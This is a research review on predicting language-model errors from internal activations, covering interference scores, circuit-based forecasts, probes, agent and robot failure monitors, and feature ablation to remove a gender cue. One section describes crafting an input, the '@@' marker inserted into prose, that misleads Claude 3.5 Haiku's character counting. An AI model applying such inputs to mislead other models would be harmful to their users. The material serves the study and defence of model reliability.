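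They began with SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice". They trained 24 small Transformers of four sizes on between 4% and 80% of the possible commands, and estimated the direction of each word by averaging its activations over commands containing it. PR-AUC was above the failure rate for every model. The correlation between CI and a correct answer was negative, as predicted, in 21 of the 24 models, but never stronger than −0.28. The other three were more than 99% accurate, so there were few errors to predict. CI was less useful for the shortest commands, where many errors seemed to come from confusing the operators (for example, jumping three times in response to "jump twice") rather than from interference.

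The other two experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, a language model from Meta. In the multi-hop experiment, the model had to combine two facts, for example to give the birth year of the author of *1984*. Lu and colleagues kept only questions where the model could supply each fact separately, in this case by naming the author and by giving George Orwell's birth year. They computed CI from the model's activations on these two simpler questions. Across 26 sets of questions, CI's correlation with a correct answer was −0.21, and PR-AUC was again higher than the failure rate. They also report a correlation of −0.855 after sorting the questions into bins by CI, but that figure is based on bin averages, which remove most of the variation between individual questions.

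In the multilingual experiment, each fact's direction came from the English version of the question. A set of perpendicular directions, estimated from 8,000 texts, represented each language, and CI combined the fact's overlaps with all of these directions. The table gives the results for all ten languages.

| Language | Failure rate (baseline) | PR-AUC | Correlation of CI with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
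| Dutch | 0.22 | 0.42 | −0.29 |
| Russian | 0.33 | 0.50 | −0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.33 | 0.51 | −0.26 |
| French | 0.35 | 0.49 | −0.13 |
| Hungarian | 0.54 | 0.66 | −0.19 |
| Chinese | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.08 |
| Ukrainian | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.18 |
| Japanese | 0.61 | 0.70 | −0.27 |
| Vietnamese | 0.63 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Korean | 0.71 | 0.77 | −0.09 |

CI beat the baseline in every language. The gain was largest in Dutch, where PR-AUC was almost twice the failure rate, and smallest in Chinese and Korean, at 0.06. CI is a real but weak signal of whether a particular question will fail.

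### How much the method knew about failures

CI can rank a combined question without running the model on it, but Lu and colleagues did use some combined questions to choose settings. They chose which layer to take activations from by testing on a validation set (10% of the data), so they knew which of those questions the model got wrong. In the multilingual experiment, they also used validation data to choose how many directions should represent a language.

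This probably did not create the result, since choosing among a limited number of settings is unlikely to produce a useful ranking of the other 90%. If the reported scores include the validation questions, they will be slightly too high. The larger, practical problem is that a developer with a new task would have to write and run some combined questions before using CI, which is the work CI is supposed to save. Choosing a layer on Dutch questions and testing it unchanged on Korean ones would better show how well the method works without combined questions from the new task.

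Another adjustment had a larger effect. Activations tend to cluster by prompt type, so Lu and colleagues subtracted each cluster's average before measuring angles. Without this step, the multi-hop correlation is +0.18 instead of −0.21, and CI would rank the easier questions as harder. They identified the clusters by inspecting plots of the activations. They also justify the step with a plot of interference against accuracy on the combined questions, where the expected relationship appeared within groups but not overall. The correction makes sense, but they had seen some of the failures when they argued for it.

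A developer deciding what to translate may care more about weak topics than about single questions, so Lu and colleagues also tried to predict accuracy on 20 topics in each of eleven languages, including English. The correlations between CI and accuracy ranged from −0.06 for Vietnamese to −0.66 for Japanese, and only four were statistically significant at the 5% level. A simpler measure, the smallest overlap between any two directions, was significant in nine languages, while the largest overlap was significant in one. This fits poorly with the theory, which implies that the largest overlaps should harm accuracy most. Lu and colleagues prefer CI because it was the most stable measure across all their experiments.

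Beating the failure-rate baseline is also easy, and shows only that CI is better than a random ranking. How often a person or place is mentioned in the language, or the model's validation accuracy on each topic, might predict the same errors. In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) predicted errors from the probabilities a model assigned to the words of its input, without using its activations or answers. They beat standard baselines on five datasets of difficult language, such as idioms. Their method needs the finished question, whereas CI is meant for questions nobody has written yet. But all the questions in Lu and colleagues' experiments already existed, so they could have compared the two methods.

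### An illusion for a model that counts characters

A more detailed account of a mechanism can lead to a specific text on which the model fails. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only a sequence of numbers that stand for word fragments, and these don't directly give the length of a line. It has to estimate the number of characters in the current line, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word will fit.

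In the main example, the current line contains 42 characters, the limit is 50, and the next word is "aluminum". The word doesn't fit, and the model gives a line break a probability of 0.79.

The researchers found ten features that respond to different ranges of the character count. They also found attention heads that help compute the count by attending to the previous line break. When they replaced the part of the activations that represents the count with its average for a different count, the model's line break prediction changed. This is good evidence that the model uses the count.

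They then examined the same heads in other kinds of text. In lists of changes to computer code, the characters "@@" mark the start of a section, and some heads attended to this marker as well as, or instead of, the previous line break. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that inserting "@@" into ordinary prose, without changing the length of the line, should draw attention away from the line break and disturb the count. They called this a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings that make people misjudge the length of a line. On the aluminum prompt, the heads did attend to the marker, and the model no longer predicted the line break as before.

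To test whether any unusual characters would have the same effect, they inserted 180 different two-character sequences at the same two places in that prompt. Most had a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. A few greatly disrupted this prediction, and most of those looked like code or separators. Sequences that diverted more of the heads' attention also tended to change the prediction more.

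The illusion also occurred when the researchers asked the model which of two texts was shorter, regardless of the options' order. When the text after the "@@" marker was longer than the other option, the model chose the other option as shorter, as it would if it started counting at the marker. This is stronger evidence for the proposed mechanism than the disrupted line break, because general confusion from strange characters would not depend on the length of the text that follows.

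All 180 insertions went into one prompt, and "@@" was the only sequence the researchers derived from the heads' behaviour. They found the other disruptive sequences by trying a long list, which a black-box tester could also do. The internal features were more important for finding the mechanism. The team had first tried probes and activation swaps without examining the features, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities.

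The same illusion may not work on other models. Haiku represents the count in its first layers, but in the open models studied in T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, information about position usually peaks in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues also recommend studying behaviour that a model performs consistently well, since it is likely to have a clearer mechanism, but developers most need warnings about tasks where performance is less consistent.

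### A forecast that failed

Researchers have used one of the most studied circuits in a language model to make two forecasts from nearly the same inputs, and only one succeeded. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Researchers also use this task to test predictions of individual errors, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

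The circuit seemed to implement a simple algorithm that finds the names, discards any that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others reduce the attention paid to it, and a final group copies the remaining name to the output.

The circuit should work only if the correct name appears once. Wang and colleagues therefore added a sentence that repeated the correct name, "Mary". GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause more errors. The prediction was correct, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

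*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested predictions from a more literal reading of the algorithm, using 200 prompts of each of two kinds. If both names appear twice, the algorithm should discard both and have no basis for an answer. If "Mary" appears three times, a version that suppresses the most repeated name should choose "John".

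Their measure was the logit difference d, the logarithm of the right name's probability divided by the wrong name's. To make it easier to interpret, we can convert d into the right name's share of the probability that the model gives to the two names:

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If the model had no preference, d would be 0 and the share would be 50%. The shares in the table are calculated from the average d, not by counting correct answers.

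| Prompt | Answer implied by the algorithm | d, whole model | Share for "Mary", whole model | d, circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | Mary | 3.48 | 97% | 3.12 |
| "Mary" twice | none | 2.12 | 89% | 2.72 |
| "Mary" three times | John | 1.23 | 77% | 3.17 |

The model still favoured the right name in both new kinds of prompt. More surprisingly, the circuit alone did better than the whole model on these prompts, which were designed to make the circuit fail.

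Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's high score to the ablation of all connections outside it, which is how researchers isolate a circuit. The original prompts repeated only "John", so the published circuit included connections from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from a second "Mary". So when the researchers tested the circuit alone, it received no signal that "Mary" was also repeated, and it still discarded "John".

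The whole model does have those connections. When Nainani and colleagues restored them for the prompts that contain "Mary" three times, the circuit's d fell from 3.17 to 0.97, much closer to the whole model's 1.23. They had to add 20 connections to the original 110, but no new heads. The circuit already had the right heads, but the simple description of what they do was wrong.

When both names appeared twice in the prompt, some heads divided their attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". Others still attended mainly to "John", which helps explain why the model usually kept its preference for "Mary". The model did better when the right name came first, and one early head usually attended more to whichever name came first. In the published algorithm, a name is either repeated or not, but in the model the signals for the two names vary in strength and partly cancel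 out. Nainani and colleagues leave a full account of how the model chooses between the names to later work.

The results of the two studies are compatible. The circuit correctly indicated that repeating "Mary" would cause more errors, but the algorithm wrongly implied that the model would have no way to choose. If the forecast is only "more errors", an increase from 0.7% to 2% could count as a success. To test an account of a mechanism properly, researchers also need to predict the size of the effect.

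### Forecasts that nobody publishes

A researcher who expects a model to fail on an input can usually test it immediately, and has little reason to publish if the model handles it correctly. The published successes could therefore come from a much larger number of attempts, and readers cannot tell how many. Nainani and colleagues did publish a failed forecast, but they present it mainly as good news because the circuit generalised better than expected.

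Some studies report exceptions. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) examines why models asked to repeat a word many times eventually produce something else. It attributes this to the first attention layer failing to distinguish a run of repeated words from the beginning of a text. But for some words, including "dust", repetition did not produce the expected internal pattern, and the strength of the effect varied between models. Lu and colleagues report the SCAN correlations that had the wrong sign. These exceptions help readers judge how far to trust the mechanism, but readers still can't tell from them whether the researchers abandoned other ideas before publication.

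It would be better to fix a batch of inputs before running any of them, with an expected error rate for each group and controls that should cause no errors. Wang and colleagues' extra sentence about "John" is a good control, because the same account predicts errors when the sentence repeats "Mary" but not when it repeats "John". Gurnee and colleagues could have done something similar with their 180 sequences by first using the heads' behaviour in other texts to predict which sequences would disrupt the count. CI has an advantage because it scores every combination, including those that turn out to be easy. Researchers can still choose which tasks to report, but they can't quietly leave out the individual questions on which the forecast was wrong.

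## Predicting whether a single answer is wrong

An operator who knows that a model makes more errors in Korean than in Dutch still needs a run-time prediction to know which Korean answers to distrust. Huang and colleagues tried to base such predictions on a known mechanism. They assume that a model that reliably gets a task right has a systematic method for solving it. If the model isn't using that method on an unfamiliar question, its answer is probably wrong.

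### Copying a result from one question to another

Huang and colleagues' price task asks a model whether an item's price falls between two limits. According to earlier research, a model solves this by checking whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, and it answers yes only if both checks pass. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Huang and colleagues found the result of the lower check in layers 8 to 10 and that of the upper check in layers 11 and 12, at the point in the text where the price appears.

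They found these results with distributed alignment search, which learns a small set of directions in the activations. The search takes two questions, A and B, that the model answers correctly. It replaces the part of A's activation that lies along the directions with the same part of B's, and leaves the rest of A's activation alone. It then adjusts the directions until the model's answer to A changes in the way that the two-check account implies. In symbols, the new activation is

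h_new = h_A + R·Rᵀ·(h_B − h_A)

The columns of R are the directions, and multiplying a vector by R·Rᵀ keeps only the part that lies along them. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the first encodes the result of the check. If h_A = (3, 5) and h_B = (−2, 1), then h_new = (−2, 5).

Counterfactual simulation makes the same swap with a question the model may have got wrong. Suppose the test question is whether an item at 2.50 lira costs between 3 and 8 lira. The price is too low, so the check against the lower limit should fail. The researchers copy the result of that check into a question the model is known to get right, such as whether an item at $7 costs between $5 and $10. The model normally answers yes. If it did the check properly on the test question, it should now answer no. If it still answers yes, the check went wrong, and its answer to the test question is suspect.

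The researchers repeat the swap with several known questions and do the same for the upper check. The test question's score is the share of swaps that produce the expected answer.

Value probing avoids the extra runs. It trains a classifier to predict the intermediate result, such as whether the lower check passed, from the part of the activation that carries it. The training uses only questions that the model answers correctly. If the classifier's output on a new question is close to the boundary between "passed" and "failed", the model's answer may be wrong.

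### Results on ten changes

Huang and colleagues tested five tasks, each with two changes that should not affect the right answer. Besides the price task, the model had to pick out the name that appears only once in a sentence, name the country of a city, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and obey an instruction to hide its knowledge of Harry Potter. Every test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The main baselines were confidence scores, which use the probability the model gives to its output, and ordinary probes trained on right and wrong answers.

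The table gives AUROC for five of the ten changes. The confidence column shows the best of four versions that the researchers tried.

| Change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe at the end of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in lira instead of dollars | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Chinese names in the name task | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
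| City task in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Extra option: "The correct answer is A" | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Reworded Harry Potter prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. Its advantage ranged from very large on the Chinese names to small on the last two rows. The results for confidence depended heavily on how the researchers calculated it. With longer Harry Potter passages, the probability of the answer itself scored 0.931 and the probability of the first few word fragments scored 0.626. With the reworded prompt, the first measure scored 0.491 and the second scored 0.739, so an operator wouldn't know in advance which to trust.

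On familiar questions, the new method often did worse than the ordinary probe. For multiple-choice questions it scored 0.785, below both confidence (0.810) and the probe (0.804). The probe also scored higher on the price task (0.955 to 0.907) and the Harry Potter task (0.940 to 0.919). Huang and colleagues think the method did poorly on multiple-choice questions because they know little about how the model answers them. Questions about algebra and international law share only their format, so the researchers could locate the model's choice of option but not the reasoning behind it.

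The balanced test sets can make these scores look more useful than they would be in practice. If a detector catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 20% of right ones, 80% of its flags are correct on a balanced set. On the lira questions, about 90 of every 1,000 answers would be wrong. The detector would flag 72 of those along with 182 right answers, so only 28% of its flags would be correct.

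### What the method needs to know beforehand

Counterfactual simulation requires someone to have worked out how the model solves the task. For the price task, that knowledge makes the method unnecessary, because anyone who can state the two checks can calculate the right answer. The method would be more useful for factual questions, where the operator doesn't know the answer. But for those questions, the expected result of the swap comes from the model's own output. If a model firmly places a city in the wrong country, the swap should transfer that wrong country as expected, and the method would miss the error.

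Choosing changes that lowered accuracy also seems to have favoured the method, judging by the researchers' own results for the city task. In one version, the prompt gave two example cities from a single country before asking about a city elsewhere. When the examples came from Vietnam, accuracy hardly fell, from 90% to 89%, and the best confidence score did about as well as counterfactual simulation (0.933 against 0.932). When they came from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the result for the best confidence score fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931. So counterfactual simulation is most useful when something has already gone noticeably wrong, which is when an operator most needs it. But the average over the ten changes is a poor guide to how it compares under milder ones.

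The method also used wrong answers indirectly, because the researchers picked the layers with the highest AUROC on a validation set that was half errors. Those errors were on familiar questions, so the OOD results are still a fair test of transfer. A developer with no recorded errors would have to choose the layers another way.

The method's most important limitation is that it can't predict anything until the model has processed the question. It then needs another run for every swap. An operator can use it to flag an answer about prices in lira for checking, but can't use it to learn, before such questions arrive, that lira will cause errors.

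The results support Huang and colleagues' view that it helps to look at features the model uses. On the Chinese names, an ordinary correctness probe scored 0.607 at the end of the prompt and 0.806 on the activations that carry the intermediate result. But a causal role is not enough, because some activations in earlier layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly. The model probably computes these activations easily whether or not it answers correctly. A causal role is not always necessary either, since some attention heads in the bracket models predicted a rule that they worked against.

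### A second test on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tried both methods on judgments about code. They asked two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, whether a program was correct, then tried to predict whether the model's answer was right. This task has no known algorithm, so they assumed only that a model forms an internal yes or no before it answers, and they searched for the directions that carry it.

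For Qwen3-Coder, value probing worked best when the programs were in a different language from those in training, such as C++ instead of Python. Its AUROC was 0.09 higher than that of confidence and, on average, 0.04 higher than that of the best method that ignored causal roles. The advantage wasn't consistent for gpt-oss, or when the researchers moved between a set of programming-contest problems and a set of practical tasks, where no method predicted verdicts reliably.

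In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the swaps usually beat value probing, which scored only 0.611 on the Chinese names. Campos and colleagues found that the improvement on code came from the learned directions rather than the swaps. Both studies therefore support one part of the idea, which is to find where the model represents its verdict or intermediate result and look there for signs of uncertainty.

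Another way to predict errors from a mechanism is to make it small enough to run by itself. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trained models further so that one behaviour ran through far fewer connections, then used the resulting circuit to predict the original model's errors. The circuit's median AUROC was 0.894, compared with 0.645 for a circuit of the same size taken from the unmodified model. All 11 settings with enough errors to test involved subject–verb agreement or repeated sequences, and the test examples were of the same kind as the training examples, so the results don't show whether the method works on unfamiliar inputs.

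### Ordinary probes on unfamiliar data

Most work on error prediction uses probes without proposing a mechanism. Many of these studies report that probes transfer well to new data and others report that they fail, partly because the studies test different kinds of change in the data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes and tested them with training data that was increasingly different from the test data.

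They measure success with the prediction-rejection ratio. An operator discards the answers that look least reliable, and the ratio reflects how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves. Discarding at random scores 0 and the best possible order scores 1. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on questions with short answers:

| Training data for the probe | Probe on a middle layer | Probe on the last layer | Probability of the answer |
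|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Several other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The last column needs no training, so it stays the same. Across all methods and both language models tested, only one combination of a probe with the answer's probability beat this column on unfamiliar data, and only in the second row (0.59). For long answers such as summaries, nearly every method, including the answer's probability, was close to chance outside the training data. Probes did somewhat better when another language model graded the answers, but they still lost accuracy as the data changed.

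Stacey and colleagues also found that probes trained afresh on each dataset could still separate good answers from bad ones, so the information is still in the activations, but along a different direction. The gap between the two probe columns is small in the first row and large in the third, so a researcher who tested only on familiar data would have had little warning of how much the choice of layer mattered.

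Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that confidence became unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, possibly because they changed the test questions in ways that made the language model itself less accurate. Stacey and colleagues changed only the probe's training data, so the model was answering ordinary questions throughout. A model's confidence may be a safe choice when only the probe faces unfamiliar data, but a poor one when the model does too.

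A larger predictor can do better. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) built Gnosis, a network of about 5 million parameters that takes as input the last layer's activations and all the attention patterns over a whole answer. They trained it on mathematics problems and trivia questions. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B, Gnosis scored an AUROC of 0.95 on competition mathematics, compared with 0.86 for a probe on the final answer and 0.79 for a measure of uncertainty in the model's word probabilities.

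Ghasemabadi and Niu tested transfer on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions unlike the training data. Gnosis scored 0.80, compared with 0.73 for word probabilities and 0.69 for the probe. Its lead over word probabilities shrank from 0.16 to 0.07. Gnosis transferred better between models of the same family. A version trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.93 on mathematics answers from a 4-billion-parameter model in the same family, close to the 0.96 of a version trained on the larger model itself. Transfer was weaker between models that reason at length and models that answer directly.

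Ghasemabadi and Niu interpret these scores as evidence that a model's activations contain signs of its own mistakes. They compared their method with large external judges, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not with a predictor that used only the question's difficulty or the answer's length. Other researchers have since found that such a predictor can be very hard to outperform.

### A hard question or a failing attempt

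Campos and colleagues had this difficulty when they predicted whether a program was correct, rather than whether the model's verdict was correct. Those predictions transferred fairly well between sets of problems, but mainly because the methods detected problems on which the model tends to fail. The methods were much worse at ranking programs written for the same problem.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two programming tasks. An AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, attempted each one ten times. It solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor with no information about the individual attempts could assign a failure risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the first task and 0.9 to every attempt at the second.

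There are ten failures and ten successes, so AUROC compares 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, and the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both attempts are at the same task, so they tie and count half. The predictor ranks the last pair incorrectly. Its AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although it can't distinguish failures from successes within either task.

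The general formula separates the two abilities:

AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC between tasks)

Here w is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same task. It is 0.18 in the example, but it was below 0.0007 in the collections of agent attempts that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied. In collections that large, the overall AUROC contains almost no information about whether a predictor can tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. In the usual design, with one attempt per question, w is zero.

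In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) used this distinction to re-examine a probe that used the first four word fragments of a model's reasoning and seemed to predict whether its answer to a mathematics problem would be right. In a close reconstruction of that experiment, the probe's AUROC was 0.849. When Bulut compared only attempts at the same problem, using 22 problems with 256 attempts each, the AUROC fell to 0.496, no better than guessing. On a separate set of 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a predictor that used only the outcomes of other attempts at the same problem scored 0.873.

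Bulut did find some information about individual attempts. A probe trained to ignore differences between problems reached 0.556 after 32 word fragments. Most of the signal came from three problems that the model usually solved. In two of them, the failed attempts were much shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning, so length alone might have been enough to predict those failures.

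Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes run before the model writes anything, so repeated attempts at the same question would all get the same score. That score can only measure how hard the question is for that model. It is useful for deciding which questions to send to a stronger model, but it can't identify which of several answers to reject.

For agents, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained probes on the activations of two open models that had each attempted 500 programming tasks ten times, and always tested the probes on tasks not in the training data. Among attempts at the same task, the average AUROC was 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other. They could rule out an AUROC above about 0.55 for the first model, but not a weaker signal.

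They also tried a baseline that used only the length of the text so far, its logarithm, and the number of turns the agent had taken. Over all attempts, this baseline beat the best probe after one, three, five and ten turns, by 0.03 to 0.09. Within tasks, it was no better than guessing. The activations contained precise information about length and which software project the agent was working on, so a probe could score well overall by using either.

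Failures become easier to predict later in an attempt. In a larger set of attempts by older Llama models, the within-task AUROC of a predictor based on the visible record rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. In another collection, covering 17 models, failures were harder to predict for stronger models. Within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest, which is discouraging for using such monitors on future models.

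Whether this matters depends on how the operator uses the prediction. In simulations based on the recorded attempts, stopping an attempt early helped only when the monitor's within-task AUROC was at least about 0.84 to 0.93, and the early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55. But knowing which tasks are hard was very useful for dividing a limited number of tokens among them. With 2 million tokens, an operator who ranked the tasks by the tokens they needed and another model's success rate solved about 167 of the 500, compared with 53 for one who took the tasks in turn.

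### Robots that are about to fail

A robot can do physical damage when it fails, so a warning during the attempt is more useful than in a programming task. Two studies looked for such warnings in OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, as it handled household objects in simulation.

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, put a black rectangle over part of the camera image, which cut the robot's success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained a probe to recognise the last few steps before a failure. It reached an AUROC of 0.972 on failed runs with the rectangle. A baseline that measured how much the robot's actions varied when the image changed slightly scored 0.496. When they shifted the image instead of covering it, the same probe scored 0.689.

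Even the first result is less reliable than it looks, because the probe's training and test runs had the same tasks and starting positions. If a run failed without a clear mistake such as dropping an object, Mahato and Ren counted the time limit as the moment of failure. For those runs, a clock would have identified the last few steps perfectly and been a harder baseline to beat. The probe also gave more than three warnings per run on unaltered images, at a threshold set on those same runs.

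Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, tested whether SAE features predict a robot run's outcome better than raw activations. Over all moments in 95 held-out runs, the features scored 0.81 and the activations 0.80. They also estimated a point of no return for each failed run by restarting the simulation from saved moments and checking whether the robot could still succeed. Before that point, the features scored 0.71 and the activations 0.65, but their margins of error overlapped widely.

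Their baseline always predicted the more common outcome at each moment, so it accounted for time but not for the task. The held-out runs came from the same ten tasks as the training runs, and success rates on these tasks ranged from 12% to 80%. We calculate from these rates that a predictor that used only the task's identity would score about 0.70 over all 500 runs. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, since the 0.71 covers only some of the held-out runs, but the features may have mostly identified the task. Testing them on an eleventh task would help show whether they did.

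The features did offer a possible description of what goes wrong, which raw activations can't. Of the 30 runs in which one feature was most active, 29 failed, and its activity often rose when the gripper reached a coffee pot and then stalled. Rogers and colleagues had another AI model describe 12 such patterns, then tested whether a reader could use each description to recognise its pattern in new video clips. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 for descriptions of other features. One description scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing, and Rogers and colleagues treat every description as a hypothesis to test.

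## Removing a misleading cue before it causes errors

In 2024, Marks and colleagues tried to stop their professor-and-nurse classifier from relying on gender, a fault that a run-time warning would leave in place. They call their method Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT).

The classifier is a linear probe on Pythia-70M. It averages the activations from the second-to-last layer over all the words of a biography, then chooses a profession. To apply SHIFT, researchers find the features that the probe's answers depend on, have a person decide which are irrelevant to the task, and ablate those. They can then retrain the probe, still using only biographies of male professors and female nurses.

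### Finding the features a classifier uses

To measure how much a feature matters on one biography, researchers can set it to zero and see how the classifier's loss changes. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct profession, so it rises as the classifier becomes less sure of the right answer. The change is the feature's indirect effect:

IE = loss with the feature at zero − loss with the feature unchanged

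Marks and colleagues had SAEs at 19 points in the model, each with tens of thousands of features, so testing the features one by one would have taken far too long. They estimated the effects from gradients instead. A gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as a feature's weight f(x) increases, and a single pass backwards through the network gives the gradients of many features at once. The simplest estimate is

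IE ≈ gradient × (0 − f(x))

Suppose a feature for the word "she" has a weight of 2 in a nurse's biography, and the loss falls by 0.3 for each unit of extra weight. Setting the weight to zero would then change the loss by an estimated −0.3 × (0 − 2) = 0.6. A rise of 0.6 would cut the probability of "nurse" from 0.9 to about 0.49, so the classifier depends heavily on this feature.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same as the feature's weight falls to zero. In the earliest layers, this made the effects look too small, so Marks and colleagues used gradients from ten points between the feature's actual weight and zero. They added up each feature's effects over the words of each biography, averaged the totals over many biographies, and kept the features with the largest effects. This gave a circuit of 67 features.

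The calculation requires only the biased training data. It can therefore show which features the classifier relies on, but a person has to decide which ones it should rely on.

### Ablating 55 of the 67 features

Marks and colleagues interpreted each feature by reading the passages of general text on which it was most active, and the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. One feature responded to nursing terms such as "RN", and they kept it. A few others were related to the professions, including one for science and academia. Many of the rest detected gendered pronouns or names. Another was active on female-related words in women's biographies and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. They judged 55 features irrelevant and ablated them.

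They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. For comparison, they trained an "oracle" classifier on correct labels for all four groups. A formula from later benchmarks expresses an improvement as a share of the gap between the original classifier and the oracle:

share of gap closed = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − original accuracy)

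SHIFT closed (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 of the gap in profession accuracy. The table gives accuracies in percent. The gender column shows how often the answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so 50 means the answers carry no information about gender.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Profession gap closed | Worst-group gap closed |
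|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 69% | 64% |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 86% | 76% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 100% | 96% |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 44% | 25% |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 86% | 57% |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 100% | 100% |

After retraining, the classifier was about as accurate as the oracle, although it had never seen a labelled example of a female professor or a male nurse. Retraining on biased data did not make the classifier rely on gender again because it changed only the probe's parameters and left the 55 features off.

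The profession and gender scores together also give the classifier's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar biographies. For the familiar groups, male professors and female nurses, an answer that matches the profession also matches the gender, while for female professors and male nurses it can match only one of them. The scores therefore imply that the original classifier's accuracy was about 99% on the familiar groups and 25% on the unfamiliar ones. After ablation, the figures were about 93% and 85%.

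A developer who could test only on familiar biographies would therefore have seen SHIFT make the classifier worse. With no data to show the benefit, the developer would have had to trust an interpretation of the features. This makes the result better evidence for interpretability than an ordinary gain in accuracy would be.

### Methods with more or less information

Concept bottleneck probing also doesn't need labelled examples of the unfamiliar groups. The researchers chose 20 words related to the two professions, such as "hospital", "surgery", "tenure" and "dissertation", and used the model's activations on each word as a direction. They then trained a probe whose only inputs were the similarities between a biography's activations and these 20 directions. As with SHIFT, the person applying the method has to know what the task is about but doesn't have to think of gender. Concept bottleneck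 probing closed 69% of the gap in profession accuracy without any SAE or circuit. SHIFT did better, by about five percentage points before retraining and ten after.

The two skylines were meant to show what someone could achieve by using labels from the balanced data to choose what to ablate. For the feature skyline, Marks and colleagues ablated the 55 circuit features that contributed most to gender accuracy on that data. This skyline had the same profession accuracy as the human choices. Its worst-group accuracy was 13 points lower, at 62.9%, but this figure looks unreliable. If the four groups were equally large, the skyline's other two scores imply that its worst-group accuracy was at least 68%.

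The neuron skyline did the same with 55 individual neurons and helped much less. Marks and colleagues had planned to apply SHIFT itself to neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. In a separate test, raters scored the units most important for this task from 0 to 100 for interpretability. The SAE features averaged 81.5 and the neurons 36.0. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might find the features harder to interpret.

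*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used SAEs specialised for rarer concepts, where *Sparse Feature Circuits* had used general-purpose ones. The specialised SAEs added features that captured some of what the general SAE had left in its error term, and profession accuracy rose from 88.5% to 90.2%. But this version used labels from the balanced set to choose the features, as in the feature skyline, so it doesn't show that a person could have picked them out without those labels.

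### How much of this was a forecast

The choice of 55 features was the implicit forecast in this experiment. The test was clean in two respects. Marks and colleagues chose the features without using labels from the balanced set, and they tuned the training settings for the original classifier and the oracle, not for SHIFT.

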